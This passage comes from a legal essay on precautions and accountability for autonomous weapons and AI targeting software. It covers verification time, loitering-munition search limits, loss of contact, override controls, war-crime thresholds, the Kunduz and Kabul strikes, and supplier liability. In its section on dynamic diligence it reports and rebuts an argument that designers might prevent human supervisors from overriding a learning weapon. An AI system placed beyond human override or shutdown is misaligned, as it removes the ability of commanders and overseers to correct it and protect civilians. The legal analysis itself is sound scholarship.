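The opposing view gives more weight to military considerations when judging whether a precaution is feasible. Wolf lists slower operations, delayed attacks, greater use of resources, more risk to the attacker's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target as drawbacks that a state may weigh against the civilian lives a precaution would save. On this view, speed can be a military need, because an army that takes three days to strike an enemy's missile launchers may lose soldiers and cities to missiles fired in the meantime. The pressure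 to act quickly then comes from the enemy's missiles, so it would be odd to call it self-imposed just because the army has fast software.

A quick check is justified for some targets but not others, so it makes little sense to set one standard for a whole campaign. A mobile launcher that is raising its missile may leave or fire within minutes, and a short check of current video may be all there is time for. A fixed building that has been on a list for years will still be there tomorrow, so there is time to check it thoroughly. Before skipping a check, the commander should be able to say what would be lost by delaying that strike for an hour. Striking fewer targets that day is not a good enough reason, because it would excuse a poor check on every target, however unimportant.

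The need for surprise complicates this test, because an attacker may want to hit many fixed sites in the first hours, before people and equipment can leave them, and delaying some strikes could lose that chance. But this time pressure begins only when the first missile lands, after weeks of planning. A force planning a large opening attack therefore has good reason to check its target list in advance and then recheck anything that may have changed.

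A force can also assign more reviewers when time is short. Thirty minutes for each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 team-hours, or about 21 teams working around the clock for a day. That is a modest requirement for a force able to strike 1,000 targets in the same period. Wolf recognises that extra reviewers are a military burden, and a small force under sudden attack may have none to spare. A large force that buys software to generate more target proposals, but assigns nobody to check the additional ones, will find it much harder to argue that checking them wasn't feasible.

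## What must be done once an autonomous weapon has been activated?

A person can reject a target proposed by software, but an autonomous weapon's mistaken identification can lead straight to a strike, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. The commander judges the attack when activating the weapon, but the weapon finds its target minutes or hours later, when civilians may have arrived or soldiers may have surrendered.

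Anyone who can still stop the weapon must do so if they learn that a strike would be unlawful. If nobody will be able to stop it, the commander has to limit it before activation so that the conditions at that time are likely to still hold at every strike.

### When the attack begins

The duty to cancel or suspend applies to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon's attack begins at activation or only when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC treats each strike on a particular target as a separate attack that begins at activation, because people must make the legal assessments and cannot count on another chance to make them. It cites the 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

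On this view, the duty to cancel applies while the weapon is searching. If the attack began only when the weapon found a target, people might have a second or two to cancel it. Even on that reading, a commander who learned earlier that civilians had entered the area could not ignore them, because the duty of constant care applies to the whole operation. The ICRC adds that users must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own.

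### When nobody can stop the weapon

Many ordinary weapons cannot be recalled either. Jensen cites a missile and a field gun as examples, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who call the inability to abort after launch "the essence of a projectile weapon". Jensen's view is that the attacker must keep applying the law until launch and call off the attack if it becomes unlawful before then.

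The comparison with artillery works for short flights. A shell lands within a minute or so at a place the gunner chose. When a weapon searches for six hours, the situation has hundreds of times longer to change, and the user has chosen only an area. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomy as putting distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences. Artillery has long involved distance in space, but very little in time.

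A commander who cannot cancel a strike does not violate the duty to cancel by letting it proceed. However, an investigator would ask whether the commander had a feasible alternative when deciding to use a weapon that nobody could stop. The ICRC's position is that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

### Must a person decide on each strike?

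Jensen argues that a human need not be the one to apply the law, since he reads it as leaving open who or what does so. He quotes Ney, the Pentagon lawyer, who saw "nothing intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon manually and regarded human control as a useful means of obeying the law. In Jensen's view, states can build precautions into a weapon in advance, but every autonomous weapon must also be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors.

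Jensen's condition is strict if applied literally. A weapon whose only sensor is a radar receiver can detect that a radar has gone silent, but not that a school bus has stopped beside it. If the weapon also has no communications link, nobody can send it that information. The condition would therefore rule out using this weapon anywhere a bus might come, which is close to the ICRC's position.

Although the ICRC does not ask for a human decision at each strike in every case, it wants designers to let users monitor a weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. The two sides therefore agree that it must be possible to stop an attack, but disagree about whether a machine may stop it and how much new law is needed.

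McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, takes a position between them. He finds that IHL requires no particular degree of human intervention, but reasons that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their own legal obligations. They need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does. He treats this as risk management, in which people watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. They might need almost no ability to intervene if the weapon operates for ten minutes on an empty sea, but might need it throughout the attack if the weapon operates over an inhabited valley.

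This seems the best account of existing law, since the treaty places duties on people without prescribing how they control their weapons. Its weakness is that "sufficient" is no more precise than "appropriate". Diplomats have not settled the matter. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the chair of the UN expert group wrote in April 2026 that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states had pressed for binding language requiring this at the group's March session, but delegations were sharply divided.

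### A radar hunter set for 30 minutes or six hours

A commander's knowledge can go out of date, as an invented example shows. Suppose bombers will cross a valley shortly after five in the morning. To protect them, a commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It homes in on signals from one model of military radar anywhere in an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. It has no camera and no communications link. Images taken just before launch show three of these radars in open farmland, with nobody close enough to be hurt.

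If the commander sets the weapon to run for 30 minutes, the images will still be fairly reliable. A radar crew that needs ten minutes to pack up and ten to set up again has ten minutes left to drive. At 30 kilometres an hour it can get five kilometres away, so planners can check the villages within that distance before launch. Few farmers will be in the fields by half past five.

If the commander sets it for six hours, the radars could be anywhere in the square by the end, including beside a school that has since opened. More people will also have had time to reach them. Suppose that in each half-hour there is a 2% chance that civilians arrive near a given radar and stay there:

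| | After 30 minutes | After six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of civilians near a given radar | 2% | 22% |
| Chance of civilians near at least one of the three | 6% | 52% |

The calculation treats every half-hour and every radar alike. In reality the risk would probably rise faster, because people get up and go to work.

The military advantage can change too. The ICRC accepts that when a strike on a radar is part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the commander may assess the strike's advantage in light of the whole attack, provided that the larger attack has defined limits. If the bombers landed safely at six, destroying a radar at 11 o'clock may still be useful, but it no longer protects them. The commander therefore can't count their safety as an advantage when weighing the civilian harm from that strike.

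A six-hour search can still be lawful. In a desert without roads or settlements, the risk might stay close to zero all day. But in the valley, the commander would need evidence about what happens there between half past five and eleven, which a photograph taken before dawn cannot provide.

The shorter setting has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who knows about it can leave the radars off for half an hour and then switch them on. A weapon overhead for six hours might keep them off all morning without hitting anything. The commander could get similar coverage by launching 12 weapons in succession, each after a new set of images, but this takes more weapons and more reconnaissance.

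A communications link might be less burdensome. Suppose that at half past seven a reconnaissance crew sees families sheltering beside one of the radars. If the staff have a link to the weapon, they can call it off or exclude that part of the valley, and they must do so if a strike there would be unlawful. Without a link, they cannot stop the weapon even though they know about the families.

### Limits the commander can set

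The limits a commander sets on a mission can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises a three-part series in *International Law Studies*. The series follows human decisions from software designers to commanders to operators. Operators guide, observe and terminate operations, but in some ways they have the least control of the three. They may tire, lose concentration over a long watch or be unable to keep up with the machine. Commanders can restrict the area, time period and types of target before any of these problems arise.

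The table sets out the main controls, including those that work after activation.

| Control | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited area | Strikes in places nobody has checked | Targets can escape across the boundary |
| Limited time | Reliance on outdated information | The enemy can wait for the weapon to expire |
| Limited target types | Attacks on objects that are military only temporarily | Enemy troops in civilian vehicles escape |
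| Limited number of strikes | One fault causing many wrongful strikes | More launches against a large force |
| Stopping when contact is lost | Strikes that nobody can call off | The enemy can defeat the weapon by jamming |
| Stopping or asking when outside the commander's intentions | Strikes that are late or in the wrong place | Lost targets, and radio signals the enemy may detect |
| Monitoring and override | Changes the weapon cannot detect | Staff, communications and delay |
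| Review after action | Repeating the same error in the next attack | Time, recordings and analysts |

Limits on area and time reinforce each other. A weapon active for ten minutes over a whole province could still strike in hundreds of places that nobody has examined. A small area is easier to monitor, which may justify a longer search if someone can act on what the observers see.

The limit on strikes deals with what McFarland calls "runaway failure", in which a faulty weapon keeps going because no person can intervene. A loitering munition with one warhead can strike only once, but a force that launches 50 of them with the same faulty software may carry out 50 wrong strikes. The limit should therefore cover the whole group. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a partial precedent, because it exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to find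 a single target and equipped to destroy and deactivate itself.

Directive 3000.09 requires some limits in a weapon's design. Under the 2023 text that Danzin reproduces, testing and training must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

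This is a useful safeguard against a weapon that strays, but it does not solve the school bus problem. If a weapon strikes the intended type of radar in the intended area at the intended time, its software will detect no departure from the commander's intentions. The requirement also works only if the weapon can detect that it has crossed a limit. An enemy who fakes satellite signals may cause a weapon to navigate as if it were still inside its area. A simple timer that does not depend on those signals is harder to manipulate.

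### What should happen when contact is lost?

A weapon that loses its link to its operator can carry on, circle and wait, return, land or destroy itself. The commander should know before launch which of these it will do. A 1907 Hague convention on naval mines dealt with an early version of this problem by prohibiting unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

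The same choice arises when the link works but the operator does not answer. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* imagines a drone that asks for permission to strike a vehicle. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and the drone strikes with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The essay objects to judging the case by the operator's control alone, since designers and planners also shaped the outcome. Someone had decided long before the mission that the drone would strike if the operator did not answer. If it had been set to hold fire instead, the vehicle might have escaped, but the six noncombatants would have lived.

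Requiring every weapon to stop when it loses contact would let an enemy defeat all of them with a jammer. But if they all carry on, jamming removes human supervision just when something unexpected may be happening. A commander can instead allow a weapon that has lost contact to finish attacking a target that an operator has already confirmed, but not to search for a new one. Over a closed military zone, the commander might reasonably allow it to search for a few more minutes.

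The directive allows these choices. A weapon that has strayed outside the commander's intentions and has no link to an operator has to stop, because it cannot obtain the operator's input. But if the commander intended from the start that the weapon would operate without contact, losing the link does not trigger the requirement. The protection therefore depends on whether that intention was reasonable.

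### Dynamic diligence

West draws on Peter Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence" for monitoring, testing and reviews. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2019), an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, describes how the standard divides control during an attack. The weapon must be able to trigger human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians, and people must be able to override it at any time. Margulies does not require them to approve every strike. He accepts that approval may not be feasible when a fast reaction is crucial, and regards it as an empirical question whether human input reduces civilian casualties or adds to the risk.

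An operator who has to watch six uneventful hours of video is likely to miss the moment that matters, so it helps if the weapon requests review when a setting is risky. But the weapon has to detect the risk first, and the radar hunter in the valley would never request review because of families it cannot detect. Requests from the weapon therefore need to be combined with outside observation, and with boundaries beyond which it must always request review.

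The Georgetown article objects to the permanent override. It imagines a future learning weapon that chooses a target where ten civilians will die, and a supervisor who overrides it to attack another target that looks more lawful. The supervisor's choice is meant to turn out worse, although the printed example gives it the lower death toll, which must be a slip. On this reasoning, the duty of constant care could require designers to prevent people from interfering. The article prefers a test by another scholar, Schuller, who asks whether the weapon's compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. It would add a duty to make compliance as predictable as feasible.

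The objection shows that human intervention can do harm, but it is a weak argument against all overrides. In the example, the supervisor chooses a different target. A control that only stops the weapon would not allow that. Using it would spare the people at both places but lose or delay the military gain, and that loss or delay may be serious if the target is a missile about to hit a city. The argument also depends on designers knowing in advance that the machine will judge better than the supervisor, even when the supervisor has information the machine lacks. The article's more practical suggestion is to test a learning weapon with different operators as well as in different terrain, because operators may trust it too much or interfere too readily.

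A review after the attack can show whether the commander's assumptions were sound. In the valley, analysts could compare where the radars were at launch with where the weapon struck, and check who was nearby. If civilians had reached one of the sites within 20 minutes, the commander could no longer treat 30 minutes as a safe limit there.

### How forces use autonomy now

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC warns that this restraint is weakening as armed forces develop swarms and more offensive weapons.

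Libya is the most commonly cited case of a departure from this practice. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* quotes an account in which weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, hunted retreating fighters there. The account describes this capability but does not establish that one of the weapons chose and killed a person while out of contact.

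In Ukraine, jamming has been a major reason for adding autonomy to drones. A pilot who steers an attack drone by radio may lose the video feed on the final approach, so developers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has selected and guides the drone the rest of the way. Such software does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as semi-autonomous. The pilot has seen the particular target, usually seconds before impact, so the problem of outdated knowledge is much smaller than with the radar hunter. That problem would grow if the software could search for another target after losing the first.

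Both sides in Ukraine have also used drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable as they fly. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot can still see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so these drones cannot replace every radio-controlled one. But when a commander has a fibre-optic drone that can reach the target, jamming is a poor reason to send a weapon that nobody can call back.

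## Who is responsible when appropriate care was not taken?

Suppose a commander, without good reason, sends a weapon that nobody can recall, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. There are separate tests for whether the attack breached IHL, whether anyone committed a war crime, whether the state is responsible, and whether anyone broke a service rule. Carelessness may be enough for a breach of Article 57 or a service offence, but it is usually not enough for a war crime.

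### Kunduz: a breach without a war crime

On 3 October 2015 the crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had meant to attack an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, reported that nobody involved knew they were firing on a hospital. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. CENTCOM nevertheless rejected the label "war crime", which it said was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

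The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) quotes the US law of war manual, which records a longstanding military practice of calling any violation of the law of war a war crime. The term is narrower in international criminal law, where it covers only violations for which a court may punish an individual.

Just Security's *What the Kunduz Report Gets Right (and Wrong)* quotes the reasons the military's own report gave for finding a breach. The gunship had recently refuelled, the crew had time to confirm the target, and nothing at the target threatened the convoy they were protecting. They saw nine people behaving normally, but accepted the ground commander's word that everyone was hostile. The investigators called this "an unreasonable reliance" on the commander's assessment. An operator who accepts a program's "hostile" label while the video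 shows people behaving normally makes much the same mistake.

The crew's good faith did not make the attack lawful. Under IHL, a mistake of fact excuses an attacker only if it is both honest and reasonable, so a crew that could easily have checked but didn't has breached the duty to verify. In a criminal trial, however, an honest mistake can be a defence even when it is unreasonable, because someone who believes that a hospital is an enemy base does not intend to attack a hospital.

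### What a war crime requires

Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches", which states must treat as war crimes. They include wilfully making civilians the object of attack, and wilfully launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Both require that the attack cause death or serious injury.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia repeatedly held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes negligence. A reckless attacker knows of a substantial risk that the target is civilian, a risk no reasonable attacker would take, and attacks anyway. A negligent attacker should have seen the risk but did not. According to Just Security, some authorities also require a reckless attacker to be indifferent to whether civilians die. On that view, a commander who knows that a program is often wrong but sincerely hopes it is right this time might escape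 conviction.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a higher threshold. Under its Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Alex Whiting explains in Just Security's *Recklessness, War Crimes, and the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* that commentators and one ICC chamber have taken this to mean near certainty. The crimes of attacking civilians and hospitals also require the attacker to have intentionally directed the attack at them. In the Katanga case, the ICC declined to extend liability to people who merely accept a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). Common-law lawyers generally take "intentionally" to mean purpose or knowledge, but some lawyers trained in civil-law countries give it a much wider meaning,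 according to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016).

The table applies these thresholds to a strike that kills civilians. The last column anticipates the American offence of dereliction of duty.

| What the commander believed | Breach of Article 57? | War crime on the Yugoslav tribunal's approach? | War crime at the ICC? | Dereliction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believed the target was military | No | No | No | No |
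| Believed it, but carelessly skipped an easy check | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Knew of a substantial risk that it was civilian | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Knew it was civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with graver offences |

Lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough under customary law. Just Security points out that Article 10 of the Rome Statute disclaims any effect on other rules of international law. The tribunal also made its rulings after states had adopted the Statute, and few states objected. Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not be enough. Whiting accepts that custom offers support for recklessness, but notes that several states have copied the whole Statute into their own law. Article 10 seems to settle the narrower point that the Statute did not abolish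 liability for recklessness, but it doesn't help a prosecutor at the ICC, who has to prove intent. Some courts would therefore punish the recklessness that UN investigators attributed to American forces at Minab, and others would not.

The earlier town road example shows how much the threshold matters. The software flagged 67 vehicles there, of which 49 were civilian. If a commander knows this and orders a strike on one flagged vehicle without any check, the 73% chance that it is civilian is a substantial risk, but well short of near certainty. If the commander orders strikes on all 67, some are practically certain to hit civilians, and a prosecutor could argue that the commander intended those deaths. But an order to strike all 730 flagged vehicles on the supply route is also practically certain to hit civilians, even though each strike is 99% likely to be correct.

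Courts have not yet had to decide whether to judge such an order strike by strike or as a whole. Bo (2025) reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software.

### Command responsibility

Under customary law, commanders are also criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, that the crimes were about to be committed or were being committed, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them. The same applies if they fail to punish crimes already committed. They must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crimes.

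Under the "had reason to know" standard, a commander must have had some warning. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, quotes the Yugoslav tribunal's test, which requires information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Commanders who received no such information are not guilty just because they failed to look for it. Under the Rome Statute, the test is instead whether a military commander "should have known", which many lawyers read as a negligence standard. That standard could apply to a colonel who never arranged for anyone to report wrongful strikes.

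Command responsibility can be used against careless commanders, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If an operator approves strikes on people he knows to be civilians, and the commander has read a review showing this and does nothing, the commander is liable even without having wanted any of the deaths. If the operator was merely careless, there is usually no war crime for the commander to have prevented.

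An autonomous weapon cannot take the operator's place in this scheme. Human Rights Watch gives four reasons:

1. A machine has no criminal intent, so it cannot commit the underlying crime.
2. A commander may have no warning of what it will do.
3. Nobody can usefully punish it, and it may act too fast for anyone to prevent the strike.
4. The commander may lack effective control, for example when communications fail.

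The first reason is decisive by itself. *War Torts*, an article on accountability, explains that if there was no underlying crime, the superior had nothing to prevent. The other three depend on the weapon and the situation. For instance, Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful strike by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It generally should if the robots run the same software, since copies share faults in a way that soldiers in the same platoon do not.

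It is better to treat the machine as a weapon and examine the commander's own decision to use it. If the commander knew that it would probably attack civilians, the prosecution does not need to show that a subordinate committed a crime. Human Rights Watch replies that this changes little, because a commander will rarely have foreseen the particular attack. This difficulty in proving intent also arises with ordinary weapons.

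A person might also commit a crime by failing to stop a weapon. Bo, in an article described by the Asser Institute, considers a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. In the valley example, an operator with a working link might watch the weapon dive towards sheltering families and do nothing. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the law on crimes by omission seems to cover only crimes that require a result. That law therefore fits the grave breaches in Additional Protocol I, which require death or serious injury, better than the Rome Statute's crimes, which punish the act of directing or launching the attack. Legal systems also differ on whether they treat failing to act as equivalent to acting.

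### West's three tests of a commander's care

West argues that the existing law leaves no accountability gap. To decide whether a commander exercised appropriate care, she asks whether the commander:

- reasonably understood how the weapon operates;
- authorised its use in a way consistent with both its intended use and IHL;
- met a commander's legal obligations if the weapon malfunctioned or behaved unpredictably, or if a subordinate used it without authorisation.

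In her view, a commander who fails any one of these tests is liable, directly or indirectly, if a war crime follows. If every answer is yes, investigators can look for negligence, recklessness or intent among the manufacturers, programmers, testers, maintainers and operators.

These are sensible tests for an investigator to apply, but failing one does not prove a crime. A commander who never learned how a weapon works fails the first test, but perhaps only through negligence. If nobody else acted with intent or recklessness either, no war crime has occurred, so West's condition is not met. Her tests are better suited to a disciplinary hearing, where negligence can be enough.

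#### Is a commander liable if nobody is hurt?

West goes further, arguing that a commander who uses a system less capable than the available staff is liable even if no civilian is killed or injured.

As a claim about breach, this is largely right. The duties in Article 57 concern what commanders do before and during an attack, so a commander who fires on an unverified building has breached them even if it turns out to be empty. (A less capable system may still be lawful if no civilians or protected people are within its reach.)

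Whether a commander who fails to take appropriate care commits a crime when no one is hurt depends on the court. A grave breach of Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so a commander whose failure causes neither has not committed one. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians can be a crime even if no one is hurt, but the prosecution would have to prove that the commander meant to attack them. Choosing an inadequate system does not by itself prove that intent.

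American military law comes closest to West's position because dereliction of duty does not require harm. Prosecutors must prove death or grievous injury only if they allege it, according to the 2024 courts-martial manual as quoted in *Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a guide by the law firm UCMJ Defense.

### Is there an accountability gap?

Human Rights Watch argues that a fully autonomous weapon could kill civilians unlawfully and nobody would be held responsible. The machine cannot be tried. Its user is directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime, and command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Programmers and manufacturers would rarely have foreseen the attack. If a soldier murders civilians and the commander had no warning, the soldier can still be tried. If an autonomous weapon kills them, there may be nobody to try unless its earlier behaviour had alerted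 a commander to the risk. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban such weapons.

In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Dunlap replies that no legal system can guarantee accountability and that the existing tools are sufficient. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose argument Bo summarises, would worry only if the accountability gap were larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the genuine but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank is not a criminal, and Heller expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

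Bo accepts that there is already a gap but does not treat it as inevitable. She doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and most military AI works together with people. For example, software may propose a target using data that one team labelled, a second team may set the threshold, and an officer may approve the result. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst can say they felt pressed to produce a low casualty estimate, and the commander can say they relied on what looked like good information.

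Courts could try to close the gap by accepting recklessness, but Bo doubts that this would be enough. In a 2021 article that the Asser Institute summarises, she found that most cases in which people and machines work together would not meet even this lower standard, because automation changes what the people perceive. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but an operator whose automation bias leads them to trust the software completely may not notice any. Training can partly restore the possibility of conviction, because an officer who has watched the software fail in exercises will find it hard to deny knowing that it could fail. However, knowing about a general risk is not the same as noticing it in a particular strike.

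Courts could also convict the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents that found responsibility remained with pilots even as control shifted to automated systems. Something similar could happen to an officer whom headquarters gave 20 seconds for each target. The officer may have approved a target carelessly, but whoever set the pace made carelessness almost unavoidable.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any gap in responsibility comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. This is persuasive where the gap is a lack of evidence, since an armed force can decide to record who chose the training data, set the threshold and approved the strike. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, proposes building such a list of responsible people into each system's logs. But if ten people each made a small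 careless mistake, even a perfect log that identified all ten would leave a war crimes prosecutor with no case, because it would show negligence rather than intent.

West is therefore right that AI gives nobody a new legal exemption. But her conclusion that there is no gap is too strong, because international criminal law already leaves most carelessness in war unpunished, and AI may lead to more deaths from such carelessness.

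### Malfunctions and errors

West relies on a distinction by the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes between two kinds of failure for which no individual is at fault. A malfunction is an unforeseeable hardware failure, such as a fin breaking off a missile despite proper maintenance. An error is an unforeseeable software failure. For example, a missile may fail to adapt to the battlefield and hit the wrong target, or hit the right target but cause more damage than anyone expected. West thinks that weapons that use AI are more prone to errors than comparable weapons, but no more prone to malfunctions.

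Neither makes anyone a war criminal, but both definitions depend on the word "unforeseeable". If testers have reported that a program fails in snow, its failure in snow is not an error in this sense. A bug that was unforeseeable before a strike can become foreseeable once the unit has reviewed that strike. A commander who then keeps using the weapon without any change cannot rely on the distinction.

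### When the state must answer

In West's view, a state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a state's armed forces is always attributable to it, even when they disobey orders. A responsible state must stop the violation, offer appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again, and make full reparation.

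West and Seixas-Nunes argue that a state which deploys an autonomous weapon accepts the risk of its errors. That makes sense as a policy, but it goes further than Article 57. If a state tested a weapon thoroughly and its commander took every feasible precaution, an unforeseeable error may kill civilians without any breach of the duty to take precautions. The strike is attributable to the state, but that alone does not make it responsible. Victims would need a rule that makes the state pay without fault, and IHL has no clear rule that does so.

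Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *‘Handle with Care’* that several international rules require states to exercise due diligence in preventing, stopping and redressing harm from AI, which may include testing, training and continued oversight. A state that fails to do this could therefore be liable even if no individual can be held accountable. This helps when it is hard to establish what caused a strike but there is clear evidence of the state's neglect, such as fielding a program without ever testing it on civilian traffic.

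In practice, victims struggle to enforce any of this. Their own government may be unwilling to bring a claim, or may find no court with jurisdiction. The courts of the state that carried out the strike may also be closed to victims. Human Rights Watch describes three exceptions that keep the US government immune from many lawsuits, covering discretionary policy decisions, wartime combat, and conduct abroad. American courts used the combat exception to dismiss a claim by relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

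States sometimes pay for harm they cause without accepting a legal duty to do so. After Kunduz, American forces made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the medical facility. Such payments can help people quickly, but the government that caused the harm decides who receives them and how much.

### Dereliction of duty

An American officer who ignores Directive 3000.09 is more likely to face military discipline than an international court. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which the Department of Defense (2015) reproduces in its courts-martial manual, punishes dereliction of duty. The court in *United States v. Long* set out three elements of the offence: the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known of them, and was derelict through wilfulness, negligence or culpable inefficiency.

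The directive's care clause can establish the duty, and negligence is a much lower threshold than the intent or recklessness needed for a war crime. An officer argued before the United States Court of Military Appeals (1993) that it was unfair to judge line officers' tactical decisions by simple negligence. The concern is reasonable because someone under fire has less time to think, but a court can take that into account when deciding what was negligent. The manual's 2024 edition still includes neglect.

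"Appropriate care" is still a vague basis for a conviction. Prosecutors would have an easier case if an officer broke a specific instruction, such as a ban on using a program in snow. The manual also says that a person is not derelict if the failure came from "ineptitude", as the Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals notes in *United States v. Nelson*. An operator who tries hard but cannot recognise the software's mistakes may therefore have a defence, though an officer who knew this and still assigned the operator to the console may not have one.

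#### What happened after Kunduz and Kabul

The Kunduz investigation found that the conduct of 16 service members, including a general, might warrant administrative or disciplinary action. The military removed one officer from command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. None faced a court-martial, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

American military law also allows prosecutors to bring charges of dereliction or manslaughter on the basis of culpable negligence, as Whiting points out. Just Security's *US Government Concludes no "War Crimes" in Kunduz Strike* objects that the official report did not explain why the crew's errors fell short of recklessness. It may have been right not to prosecute exhausted people misled by faulty equipment and poor information, but a lack of intent does not explain why lesser charges were inappropriate.

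The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, had even fewer consequences for those involved. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found that those involved believed the car was an imminent threat. It attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but found no violation of law. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, though nobody noticed at the time. In December 2021 the Pentagon confirmed that it would discipline nobody, according to CBS News' *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

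The difference in threat may partly explain the different findings. The Kunduz crew had time and faced no danger, while the people in Kabul expected another bombing. But the people in Kabul had watched the car for eight hours, which gave them a long time to question their assumption. The full report on the Kabul strike is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the mistake was reasonable.

Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that the investigator, Lieutenant General Sami Said, called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. That may explain why no individual was negligent, but it does not show that the force as a whole took every feasible precaution. He recommended reviewing how crews check for civilians before a strike. If a better check was already feasible in August 2021, the strike may have breached Article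 57 even though nobody deserved punishment. AI spreads the work over still more people, so an investigation that looks only for one negligent person could easily miss a breach.

### Can suppliers be liable?

In 2026 the debate extended to the companies that supply military AI. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo explain in SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) that many systems will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use, and that some armed forces will depend on the suppliers' advice. A company may therefore still be adjusting a targeting program after learning about its mistakes. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) raises the question of whether providers of such systems could be criminally liable under the Rome Statute. The ICC tries only natural persons, so the defendants would have to be executives or engineers, not the company.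 The Statute's main provision on assisting a crime also requires that the accomplice acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which is hard to prove against someone who wanted to sell or repair software. Civil claims are also difficult in the United States, where, according to Human Rights Watch, a manufacturer is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications and the weapon met them, or if the claim arises from combat. The first defence fails if the manufacturer deliberately hid a danger that the government did not know about, so suppliers have a good reason to disclose poor test results.

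## How are governments turning the duty into detailed rules?

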